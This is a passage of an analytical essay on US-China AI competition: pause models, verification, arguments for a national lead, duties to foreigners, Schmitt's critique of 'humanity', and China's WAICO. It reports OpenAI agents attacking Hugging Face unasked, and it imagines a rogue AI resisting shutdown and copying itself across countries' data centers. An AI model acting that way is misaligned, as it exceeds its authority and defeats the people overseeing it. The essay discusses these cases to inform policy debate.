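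The leading country can do some of this without any agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) reports simulations of two countries in which the chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if both race at full speed. A 12-month pause for safety research reduces that to 29% if only the leader pauses and to 27% if both do. If the leader paused alone for longer, its rival would overtake it, but a joint pause can continue, and after 24 months the chance falls to 7%. This assumes that both countries comply and that the danger ends for everyone once the first country gets through it. If the second country still has to go through its own dangerous period, the chance after the 24-month pause is 79%.

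How well anyone could verify a pause is less certain. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that inspectors could easily distinguish a superintelligence project from civilian AI, and that a state could give it up without disrupting its economy. Verification has worked in the past under those conditions. But companies now develop frontier AI largely as a commercial product, and similar chips and data centers can also run ordinary services. Unless the dangerous work becomes a separate government program, inspectors may have to look inside the industry that each country most wants to protect.

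### Disagreement about the danger brings identity back

The calculations so far assume that both governments see the same danger. If they don't, the less worried one can lead both to race. Suppose Washington thinks the loss is 3 when one state races and 3.5 when both do, while Beijing thinks it is 1 in either case. (The roles could be reversed.) Neither cares about the other. By Beijing's estimate, racing alone is worth 4 and joint restraint is worth 3, so it races. Washington would have preferred joint restraint, but once it expects Beijing to race, it races too, because racing is then worth −2.5 and holding back is worth −3.

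Verification can't solve this problem. Inspectors could tell Washington that Beijing was racing, which Washington already expected, but they couldn't tell Beijing how dangerous racing was. Better evidence of the danger might help if Beijing believed it. But a rival's warnings are easy to dismiss as tactics, and Beijing reportedly dismisses American calls for a slowdown this way.

Concern for the other side could make up the difference. With an expected loss of 1, Beijing would need to give American welfare a quarter of the weight it gives its own. It could then choose restraint without accepting Washington's view of the danger, partly because it would mind leaving the Americans behind. This requires less than treating everyone equally, but it still requires some fellow-feeling, which this approach was supposed to make unnecessary.

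Roussel and colleagues leave such disagreements out of their model and suggest studying them in later work. They argue that governments increasingly recognize the danger, citing expert warnings, opinion polls, new AI safety institutes and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. This evidence shows that concern has spread, but the polls cover mainly Americans, and governments gave up little by signing. A government can call AI potentially catastrophic and still think that losing the race would be worse.

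### Work that rivals could share

The two countries might agree more easily on the size of the danger if they studied it together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines which kinds of research would be safe to share. It starts with examples of rivals that cooperated out of self-interest. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorized detonation of nuclear weapons. An accidental Soviet launch could have killed Americans, and the devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

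Bucknall and colleagues describe four ways cooperation on AI safety could backfire. It could make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up or pull ahead, expose secrets, or give a rival an opportunity for sabotage. They consider these risks in four areas of research.

| Area | Judgment | Main concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of verification | Less challenging | Inspectors may learn about sensitive hardware, and a rival could plant a flaw that lets it fake compliance |
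| Shared protocols and best practices | Less challenging | Governments and companies may push standards that favor themselves |
| Shared infrastructure, such as computers and software | More challenging | The same tools could help build dangerous systems, and a partner could tamper with them |
| Evaluations of AI models | More challenging | Tests of dangerous abilities may reveal secrets or ways to get more out of a model |

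Research on verification is not very sensitive because it usually aims to confirm a claim that someone has already made. For example, a method for proving how much computing power a company used to train a model probably does nothing to improve the model. The two sides could make sabotage harder by developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. Protocols are even less sensitive when they consist of what everyone already knows, such as a common definition of an AI incident.

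Bucknall and colleagues don't think rivals should avoid the two more challenging areas, which also contain safer projects. Testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks could require both sides to reveal what they know about attacking computer networks, but testing whether it produces false or biased statements would not. They assess the risks of cooperating but do not estimate how much any of this work would reduce the danger from AI.

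In May 2026, researchers, officials and company employees met in Singapore to update a shared list of priorities for AI safety research. More than a hundred people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and of the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. They concluded that competitors can often share safety research without giving up much, as Boeing and Airbus do with information about air safety. Their examples include some methods of verification and evaluation, standards for managing risk, and agreed thresholds at which a risk becomes unacceptable. They argue that sharing is in competitors' own interest because a serious accident in one place could harm people everywhere and turn the public against the whole industry.

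The Singapore list draws on Bucknall's work, and he contributed to the list, so it doesn't independently confirm his findings. It also leaves out sensitive intellectual property and questions of AI policy. Agreeing on how to test dangerous models doesn't commit companies to stop building them. But shared tests and thresholds could reduce disagreement about *d*, and shared verification methods could raise *p*, without anyone having to like the other side.

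### When fear of losing is stronger

Even a danger that everyone acknowledges may be too distant to change what governments do. Suppose racing brings its reward now but the expected loss of 3 comes ten years later. A government that discounts future losses by 5% a year would value that loss today at 3 ÷ 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.8, which is below the 2 points at which a state with no concern for the other would choose restraint. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the same imbalance between the immediate risk of being dominated by a rival and the future risk from misaligned AI.

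An agreement between two governments may also be too narrow. In *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, Yang (2026) objects to modeling AI agreements on the hotline between Washington and Moscow. He thinks people used that model to judge the September AI talks between Trump and Xi. A handful of states own nuclear weapons and keep them in known places, but AI spreads widely. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers use many companies' models, Chinese models grew from a small minority of traffic in February to a majority in September. These figures measure ordinary use, so they don't show that dangerous capabilities have spread equally far. For now, an agreement between the two leading countries could cover most frontier development, but it would do less about misuse of models that anyone can already download.

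*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) suggests that competition can matter more than the size of the risk. In the experiment, pairs of people played a repeated game in which unsafe development brought faster progress and more money but could lead to a setback. The chance of a setback rose the more often a player chose the unsafe option, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Players whose risk could reach 90% were no more careful, on average, than those whose risk could reach 60%. In the main analysis of 338 players, people were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. Those who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks.

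The players' own attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. But Fernández Domingos and Han examined rivalry's effects only after their planned comparisons had found nothing, so these results need repeating. More importantly, each player risked only a personal setback, and nobody could ruin the game for both. The experiment is therefore a better test of how people respond to danger in a race than of how they respond to a shared danger.

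In the model by Roussel and colleagues, whether a state should pause also depends on whether it is ahead or behind. Suppose the leader would have a 73% chance of winning if both states made the same choice, with the other assumptions as before. The leader should join a joint pause if a catastrophe would be at least 0.4 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. For the state behind, the threshold is 2.8 times. A danger large enough to make the leader pause may therefore not stop the follower from racing, because the follower has more to gain from cutting corners.

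The argument from shared danger is weakest when a government wants its rival to do badly. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes an AI arms race in which each side's security equals its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. In the two-state game, a negative *w* represents this kind of hostility. At *w* = −1/2, restraint is the best reply to restraint only if the expected loss is at least 7, compared with 2 for a state indifferent to how its rival does. At *w* = −1, where a state cares only about the gap between itself and its rival, no shared loss is large enough, because equal damage to both leaves the gap unchanged.

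A government could hardly reason this way about extinction, since it would not survive to benefit from its position. It might reason this way about a disaster it expected to survive, such as a severe economic collapse that hurt both countries equally. Shared danger can persuade states that feel nothing for each other to cooperate, but for catastrophes short of extinction they also have to limit how much they value each other's losses.

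## The case for securing a national or democratic lead first

An agreement based on shared danger can fail if one government underrates the danger or thinks it can cheat. Some people therefore want their own country, or a group of democracies, to be far enough ahead in AI that their safety does not depend on a rival's judgment. They may fear losing control of AI as much as others do, but they think the leading country has the best chance of preventing it and that it matters to everyone which country leads.

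### Why being ahead might matter

A government gets its authority from its own citizens, who pay for it, obey its laws and, in a democracy, can remove it. They have asked it to protect them, and nobody has asked it to act for humanity. On this view, an American president is like a lawyer, who may not help the other side even after deciding halfway through a trial that it deserves to win.

A promise of restraint is also worth little if the other side breaks it. *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), from the American security think tank CNAS, rates the potential for US-China cooperation as low on military norms, negligible on governments' use of AI at home, and medium-low on catastrophic risks. It concludes that even near-equal capabilities would be dangerous, because two matched rivals would undercut each other's standards. Amodei made a similar argument in a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk,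 a newsletter about China and technology, saying that if the two countries are neck and neck at every stage, it will make sense for both to keep pushing ahead.

Advocates of a lead also appeal to the interests of humanity. Past dictators needed soldiers, police and officials, who could refuse orders. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, Amodei worries that a handful of people could operate an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. The same people might add mass surveillance and propaganda aimed at each citizen for years. A government with these tools might never fall, leaving humanity in what Ord calls a "world in chains". Someone who cares about everyone equally could therefore want democracies to develop powerful AI first.

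That argument is about unchecked power, so it applies to democracies too. Amodei accepts this, and would forbid them from using AI for mass surveillance or propaganda against their own people.

Finally, a lead might give a country time to make its AI systems safe. If it is well ahead of its rivals, it can slow down and still arrive first, which it couldn't do if they were level.

### National primacy

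In September 2026, several American politicians treated leading in AI as the goal. When Democratic lawmakers asked Speaker Johnson to delay a recess and pass AI safeguards, he warned that losing the race would threaten every American. CBS News also reported that Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would "rather they be American killer robots than Chinese killer robots". Trump called warnings about AI a "sick conspiracy" that pleased only China. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that if China took the lead, "Nothing else would matter".

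Leia Wang, the Carnegie scholar, told CBS News that the US government considers AI risky but puts technological competition first when it thinks about China. That ranking makes sense if the main danger is a hostile government whose AI obeys it. Cruz's preference about who builds the robots also assumes that they follow orders, because it hardly matters who built them if nobody controls them.

### Amodei's democratic coalition

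Amodei wants democracies to be ahead so that they can slow down without falling behind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first, he writes, is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build its own successors. The second is an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

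His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outsiders ongoing access like that of an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step alone, and OpenAI soon promised to do the same.
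2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law, so they would need government help, including a waiver.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. The New Indian Express describes four levels of ambition, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons up to a full pause.

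The third level is a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, which Amodei models on SALT, the Cold War talks that capped American and Soviet missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data center where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

Pacing would not stop companies from training models. Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He now believes that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, companies would use the time to improve operations, alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside them) and testing.

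Amodei wants the lead over China to be "as large as possible", CBS News reported, to provide "the breathing room we need in order to pace effectively". Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, notes that he admits the lead limits how far democracies can pace themselves. To widen it, he wants tighter chip controls, better security, and a crackdown on distillation, in which one company trains its model on the outputs of another's.

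Amodei has a commercial interest in some of this. Controls that hold back Chinese companies help Anthropic, which was preparing a stock market listing that The New Indian Express expected to exceed two trillion dollars. Other parts of the plan, though, would cost Anthropic money. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a follow-up published in November, proposes principles for legislation. It also states that the danger depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI, a premise that the case for a lead needs. If every builder faced the same odds of disaster, it would matter much less whether a careful one came first.

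### What governments owe to foreigners

Both versions assume that a government may favor its own citizens. In 1988 the journal *Ethics* printed two rival accounts of why it may. David Miller's *The Ethical Significance of Nationality* starts from people's attachments. Members of a nation share an identity and a history, and believe they owe things to one another. Those duties are part of the relationship, much as in a family, and people don't need to derive them from a principle about human beings in general.

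Robert Goodin's *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* starts from general duties. Everyone has a duty to help a drowning swimmer, but if a hundred people on a beach all jump in, they will get in each other's way. So we appoint a lifeguard, who then has a special duty to these swimmers even though they matter no more than others. Goodin thinks states are responsible for their citizens for the same kind of reason. When someone has no state to protect them, as with some refugees, the duty falls back on everyone.

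Miller objected in *On Nationality* (1995) that a sensible scheme for dividing responsibility would hardly leave the poorest people to the poorest governments. This is a good reason to doubt that Goodin's account explains national duties as people understand them. Goodin can reply that it shows how badly those duties have been assigned.

Either account permits American officials to protect American hospitals from AI-assisted hackers before Kenyan ones, but not to expose Kenyans to a risk of extinction. Miller holds in *Reasonable Partiality towards Compatriots* (2005) that people may favor compatriots when deciding whom to help, but that the duty not to violate basic rights is just as strong toward foreigners. On Goodin's account, the lifeguard may attend to her own beach first, but she may not drive her boat through the swimmers at the next one. Goodin also points out that a state may tax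 and conscript its own citizens in ways it may not tax and conscript foreigners. If anything, then, it has less freedom to impose burdens on foreigners.

Advocates of a lead can accept all of this and reply that racing makes foreigners safer, because a less careful rival would otherwise build the same thing. The invented project had a 1% chance of killing everyone. If a rival's version has a 3% chance, and the rival is certain to build it unless the United States builds first, abandoning the project leaves everyone with a 3% risk. A farmer in Kenya would then be safer if the Americans went ahead.

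But the American project helps only if it makes the rival less likely to build. If there is still an 80% chance that the rival goes ahead, the world faces both dangers and the total risk is about 3.4%, which is worse than if the Americans had stayed out. If the chance is 50%, the total risk is about 2.5%. Building and staying out are equally risky when the chance is about two thirds. The leader therefore has to arrive first and also stop the rival's project or make it safer, perhaps by sharing its safety methods or negotiating from strength.

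### How much time a lead can buy

Suppose a rival is seven months behind and keeps up its speed. It will reach any given level of AI capability seven months after the leader could have, so the leader can delay reaching that level by at most seven months and stay first. In general, the leader can delay by no more than the length of its lead without losing first place, whether it stops completely or slows down gradually.

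ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gathers estimates of the American lead over China in AI. Epoch, a research institute that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. Epoch measures the gap by public release dates, but American companies often keep their best models internal for months, so the article adds about two months to the estimate. But Chinese companies also benefit from following closely, because they can distill American models, copy methods that already work, and buy training data later at a lower price.

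The article draws on the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, to estimate how far behind Chinese laboratories would be without distillation. The institute's researchers calculate that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which by itself should give them a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation cuts that lead in half.

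| Situation | Lead, and so the most time it can buy |
|---|---|
| Chinese companies keep learning from American models | 7 months |
| The same, counting unreleased American models | About 9 months |
| Chinese companies can no longer follow closely | 13 to 14 months |
| The lead that Anthropic hopes to secure by 2028 | 12 to 24 months |

If Chinese companies keep up their speed, the present American lead is too short to cover Amodei's "extra year or two." But an American slowdown would also slow Chinese companies, because they would have fewer new American models to learn from. ChinaTalk therefore concludes that limits on computing power or on automated AI research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Delaying the release of finished models might even preserve the gap, but this would only give companies more time to test and would not slow the growth of capabilities.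 Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could reach the 12 to 24 months in the last row by stopping distillation and the evasion of chip controls, and that such a lead would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* takes a more relaxed view. It estimates that a tenfold advantage in computing power gives a lead of one to two years, and considers the cost of safety rules too small to matter by comparison. This is a good answer to Johnson's claim that regulation would lose the race, but it doesn't show that the United States could go slowly for a year or two and still win.

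The calculation also depends on the leader knowing how far ahead it is. ChinaTalk argues that the gap is smallest in AI that writes software on its own, which may also be the most dangerous kind because such systems can attack computers and help build their successors. An official who planned around an average lead of seven months could have much less time than expected with these systems.

A rival that speeds up also reduces the time the leader gains by slowing down. Suppose the leader is six months from a dangerous level of capability and the rival is 13 months away. If the rival works 50% faster once it sees the leader slow down, it will get there in under nine months. The leader then gains less than three months instead of seven.

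The leader must also be willing to use its lead for safety. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, said the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. An official who thinks this way will never see a good time to slow down for a month to be careful. People who favor national primacy can't argue that a lead gives the leader time unless they say when they would slow down.

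Competition at home creates the same pressure. A lead over China gives an American company no lead over its American competitors, and each week it holds back, they can win its customers and researchers. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* credits OpenAI with pausing its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security and testing. Outside testers then told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model, Astra, was safe, and the company released it anyway. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that it sometimes does this but says that it sometimes doesn't. Amodei's second step is meant to solve this problem, and the argument that a lead provides time depends on that step at least as much as on chip controls.

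### How a rival might respond

Rivals may not wait while the leader uses the time its lead provides. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state making a bid for a monopoly on superintelligence should expect sabotage. Rivals have reason to stop the project because the state could use superintelligence to dominate every other country, or lose control of it and put them all in danger. They could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks and go as far as bombing the project's data centers.

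Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it could deter reckless bids for dominance. They still want the United States to compete, and they recommend that it build more of its own chips and keep advanced ones from hostile groups. They warn about a lead so large that rivals would find it intolerable. Deterrence depends on rivals being able to detect the project and damage it in time, which may be hard if the decisive advance is in software.

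A lead meant only to buy time should frighten a rival less than a bid for dominance, but only if the rival believes that is its purpose. Beijing has reasons to doubt this. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes an earlier proposal in which a democratic coalition would use AI "to achieve robust military superiority" and share the benefits with countries that support it. Under that proposal, the coalition's adversaries would eventually find it better to "give up competing with democracies". According to The Decoder, Amodei also thinks democracies may use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". A Chinese official who read these passages could reasonably see the slowdown and the chip controls as parts of one plan to weaken China.

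China's Foreign Ministry publicly answered Amodei along these lines, saying that "narratives of threat" only disrupt the global governance of AI. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times accused Amodei of trying to hold China back "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Neither statement shows what Chinese leaders would accept in private, but both make it harder to win support in Beijing for a slowdown when its American advocates also call for a larger lead.

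A wider lead can also make the follower less willing to pause, as in the model by Roussel and colleagues. The New Indian Express applies that model to Amodei's plan and argues that the follower will stop when it becomes more afraid of catastrophe, and that having fewer chips won't make it more afraid. It criticizes his essay for spending three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident information with Beijing.

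In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a modest advantage in AI models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh those factors, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it.

### How the race story reached Washington

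The case for a lead assumes that China is trying to win. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how this belief spread. American alarm began in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The following year, when the Senate questioned Mark Zuckerberg about a privacy scandal, he said that restricting American innovation would mean falling behind Chinese companies. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt called for the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI and for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration imposed broad chip controls in October 2022. By then some officials and researchers also believed that whoever first built AI with general human-level ability would gain lasting dominance.

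Many of the people who promoted the story stood to profit from it. The New Yorker reported that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding. One official concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI had won military contracts, told Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement, "America Must Win the AI War". *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he and Schmidt helped write, came out two months later and warned about trying to win too completely. In 2024 opponents of a California bill on safety testing said on a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that the bill would let China take the lead.

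Transformer's article is based on a study that the article's author helped write, and the magazine's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded some of the think tanks in the story. More importantly, a claim can be true even if people profit from making it, so the evidence about China is more telling. The country's main AI strategy does not mention human-level AI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading useful applications through the economy. Its latest five-year plan says only that China will "explore" paths to general AI, and Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralize control of the country's computing power, which a state project on that scale would require.

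Chinese leaders could change course, and companies that follow the American frontier closely will reach dangerous capabilities within months whether or not anyone in Beijing intends it. But a country that mainly follows is less likely to race ahead when the leader slows down, so caution is less risky for the United States than Trump and Johnson suggest. Talk of a race could also make the rivalry worse. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released a plan that opens by declaring a race for "global dominance in AI". A Chinese participant pointed out that this line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

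## The objection that "humanity" hides disagreement and power

Some critics are more suspicious of people who say they act for all of humanity than of governments that talk about national dominance, because with those governments it is at least clear who hopes to gain. People disagree about what they want, so someone has to decide which wishes count as humanity's. Carl Schmitt, a German jurist and opponent of liberalism who joined the Nazi Party in 1933, wrote the best-known version of this objection, and many people who detest his politics still use it.

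### Schmitt's argument

For Schmitt (1932), in *The Concept of the Political*, politics begins when people divide into friends and enemies so sharply that they might kill each other. The quarrel can start over religion, wages or anything else. A political unit is whichever group decides, in an emergency, who the enemy is. He then argues as follows:

1. A political unit presupposes an enemy, and so at least one other unit.
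2. An enemy does not stop being human.
3. Humanity therefore has no enemy, "at least not on this planet", and is not a political unit.
4. A state that fights in humanity's name is still one state fighting another, and it has claimed for itself a word that belongs equally to its opponent.

Schmitt adapted a line from the French anarchist Proudhon: "whoever invokes humanity wants to cheat." He thought invoking humanity made wars worse, because a side that claims to fight for humanity will treat its enemy as less than human and want to destroy it instead of driving it back behind its borders.

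Schmitt was just as suspicious of treaties. In the Kellogg Pact of 1928, states renounced war but kept exceptions such as self-defense, and each state judged for itself when an exception applied. He concluded that the exceptions gave the pact its real content. An AI treaty with an exemption for national security would have the same weakness, because each government could decide which of its own projects were exempt.

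Much of the argument depends on Schmitt's definition of politics. If politics includes bargaining over fishing rights, there is no reason to believe humanity needs an enemy to engage in it. Schmitt compares people who share only economic and technical arrangements to passengers on the same bus. But passengers can agree that the driver should be sober without being a nation, and a narrow agreement on AI requires little more common ground than that.

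Not everyone who invokes humanity is cheating. Opponents of the slave trade appealed to it against their own country's merchants. The Nazi Party, which Schmitt joined, treated its victims as less than human in the name of race, so avoiding the word "humanity" protects nobody. Schmitt had a stronger point when he asked who would hold the "frightening power" of a worldwide economic and technical organization. Anyone who proposes to manage AI on behalf of humanity should be able to answer that question.

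### Would an AI out of control be the missing enemy?

Schmitt's qualification "at least not on this planet" allows for an enemy that isn't human. An AI system that acted against its operators, resisted shutdown and could kill people might be one. People who fought it would not be denying anyone's humanity, which was the danger that worried Schmitt most.

But suppose such a system copies itself into data centers in the United States, China and Brazil. The United States asks the other two governments to cut the power. China suspects that the targets include computers its armed forces need, and it demands proof that would reveal how the American model works. Brazil can't check either government's claims, so it accepts help from whichever offers first and gives that government access to its networks. All three want the AI gone, but they still compete over who gives the orders and who will be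 strongest afterward. Schmitt warned that when a people relies on someone else for protection, the protector decides who the enemy is.

Before an emergency, when there is no rogue AI to fight, governments can prevent loss of control only by restraining people, such as the managers who approve a training run and the officials who pay for data centers. A rule to prevent another attack like the one by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July would have to bind OpenAI. If campaigners describe the problem as a war between humanity and AI, people who keep building AI may start to look like traitors to their species. A state that bombed a rival's data centers, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think might happen, could say, and might even believe, that it was defending everyone.

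An AI system that obeys a hostile government is that government's weapon, not an outside enemy. So a common enemy could give rivals a reason to cooperate against loss of control, but they would still have to agree on who is in charge.

### China's "community with a shared future"

China's government has its own version of the one-team idea, which it calls a "community with a shared future for mankind". President Hu Jintao used the phrase in 2012. Xi Jinping made it central to his foreign policy, and China added it to its constitution in 2018. In a 2017 speech at the UN in Geneva, Xi described a world with lasting peace, security for all, common prosperity, openness between cultures and a clean environment. The members of this community are mainly states, and Chinese officials pair the idea with national sovereignty and non-interference. The idea is therefore closer to a claim about common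 interest and joint action than to moral cosmopolitanism, which starts from individuals.

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) applies the doctrine to AI and proposes a UN-centered system of governance. One of the project's two leaders works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the other at Cambridge, and several other European academics contributed. But the writing group came entirely from Chinese institutions and the conference itself, which is based in Beijing. The report warns that no nation can escape the risks of AI and criticizes "some countries" for seeking an advantage through export controls.

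Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, set out four principles for AI in Shanghai on July 17:

- **Openness.** Countries should share the technology, including open-source models, so that all of them can benefit.
- **Security.** Laws, monitoring and emergency systems should keep AI "always under human control". Countries should also oppose "overstretching the national security concept" and placing one country's security above that of others.
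- **Respect between civilizations.** AI should not erode the diversity of cultures, and "humanity's common values" should shape it.
- **Solidarity.** Governments should agree on global rules by consensus, recognize the role of the UN and help developing countries build their own capacity.

The day before, 29 countries had signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), members commit to the UN Charter and to AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign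 Representatives* (2026) records that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam also signed two weeks later. No major Western democracy joined, as aicentral's *China Plants The Flag* notes.

Beijing argues that a few rich countries and companies control AI, and that everyone else needs access to it and a say in the rules. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programs and seminars over five years, regional centers for applying AI, and a weather warning system for 30 countries. The complaint about exclusion is fair. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) compares fifteen AI governance bodies and instruments and, according to aicentral, found that none of the eight Western or like-minded institutions put development at the center of its work. Kenya is a founding member of WAICO, so a Kenyan farmer with no say in Washington now at least has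 a government with a seat in the Shanghai organization, though Kenya's ministers would still decide how to use it.

Critics see WAICO as a bid for influence. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes an attempt to shape the rules "outside the United Nations system", although Xi spoke warmly of the UN and its secretary-general attended the signing. Analysts interviewed by Reuters and cited in Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* think China wants to write rules as well as sell AI. On this reading, China offers developing countries an alternative to American chips, cloud services and closed models. The newspaper adds that Xi's remark about national security is aimed mainly at American chip controls, and that WAICO is also a counterweight to Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries seeking secure supplies of minerals and chips.

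Xi's own record makes the principle look selective, because the principle would constrain China too if every country applied it to itself. Since 2014 Xi has promoted a "holistic" view of national security that covers politics, culture and data as well as defense, and China restricts exports of rare earths.

Still, a proposal that serves China can also be good for Kenya, and joining doesn't have to mean taking China's side. Turobov (2026) points out in *Beyond the AI arms race* that the Southeast Asian countries in ASEAN work on AI with the United States, China and India at once, which he considers a deliberate strategy. Schmitt thought that a league without universal membership mattered politically only as an alliance, but he also called the League of Nations a "very useful meeting place". WAICO could become either one. According to the June comparison of AI bodies, nobody can judge the organization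 by its conduct yet because it is still forming. One early sign of which it is becoming will be whether its other members can outvote China on something China cares about.

### Who else speaks for humanity?

Americans make similar claims. The White House plan that opens by declaring a race for dominance also promises "a new golden age of human flourishing", along with prosperity and security for the American people. OpenAI's 2018 charter says its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must put another person's interests first. A beneficiary can usually sue a bad trustee or have a court replace him, but humanity can do neither to OpenAI's directors. Anthropic says it develops AI for "the long-term benefit of humanity", and some of its directors are chosen by trustees with no financial stake in the company, an arrangement that may restrain investors but gives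 foreigners no vote.

National governments can also overrule a company's promises to the world. Financial Express reports that on June 12 the US government applied export controls to Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and that Anthropic said it had to restrict foreign access. There may have been good security reasons, but officials who answer only to Americans decided which part of humanity could use the models. Amodei's earlier proposal, in which a democratic coalition would share AI's benefits with countries that support it, also makes a good meant for everyone depend on political allegiance.

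Countries in between show the same pattern. In February 2026 India hosted a summit that adopted a declaration on AI under the principle "Welfare for all, Happiness for all", according to an opinion article in Common Dreams. India joined Pax Silica the same month.

A scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing argues in the Inquirer's *AI's greatest risk* (2025) that countries compete to define the danger. Americans talk about "existential risks" from "frontier models", which makes Silicon Valley's companies indispensable to any solution. Europeans prefer "trustworthy AI", which suits their experience as regulators. China calls AI safety a "global public good", which helps it challenge Western dominance. It is unusual for a Chinese scholar to include China in such a list, and the description of the incentives is persuasive. But the scholar goes too far in claiming that governments choose their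 stories first and find the technical threats afterward, because people can test whether AI agents will break into a company's computers, whoever benefits from the answer.

Suspicion can easily be one-sided. In September, for example, the Global Times argued that AI's risks are "inherently shared by all humanity" and accused Americans of exploiting them to hold back competitors and China. Readers could be just as suspicious of a state newspaper that presents an end to American chip controls as being in humanity's interest.

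Asking whether speakers will accept a principle when it burdens them is a better test than asking who profits. Anthropic and OpenAI accepted a modest burden when they promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The United States and China could show that they mean what they say about humanity by opening some of their own data centers to each other's inspectors.

### Race in the story of the race

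A speaker can also use "humanity" to mean mainly people like themselves. In *Yellow Techno-Peril*, McInerney (2024) connects talk of an AI arms race with anti-Chinese racial rhetoric. Her title refers to the "yellow peril", a racist fear in the late nineteenth century that Asian peoples would overwhelm the West. She also links the arms race to the "clash of civilizations", the political scientist Samuel Huntington's prediction that the main conflicts after the Cold War would be between cultures, such as the Western and the Chinese.

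American officials have sometimes spoken in these terms. In 2019 Kiron Skinner, the State Department's director of policy planning, described China as the first great power competitor of the United States "that is not Caucasian". Her description overlooked Japan and turned a dispute between governments into one between peoples. That makes the dispute harder to resolve, because governments can negotiate over their policies but not over ancestry. If Americans believe that a hostile civilization is behind China's AI program, evidence about what China's leaders want will hardly reassure them.

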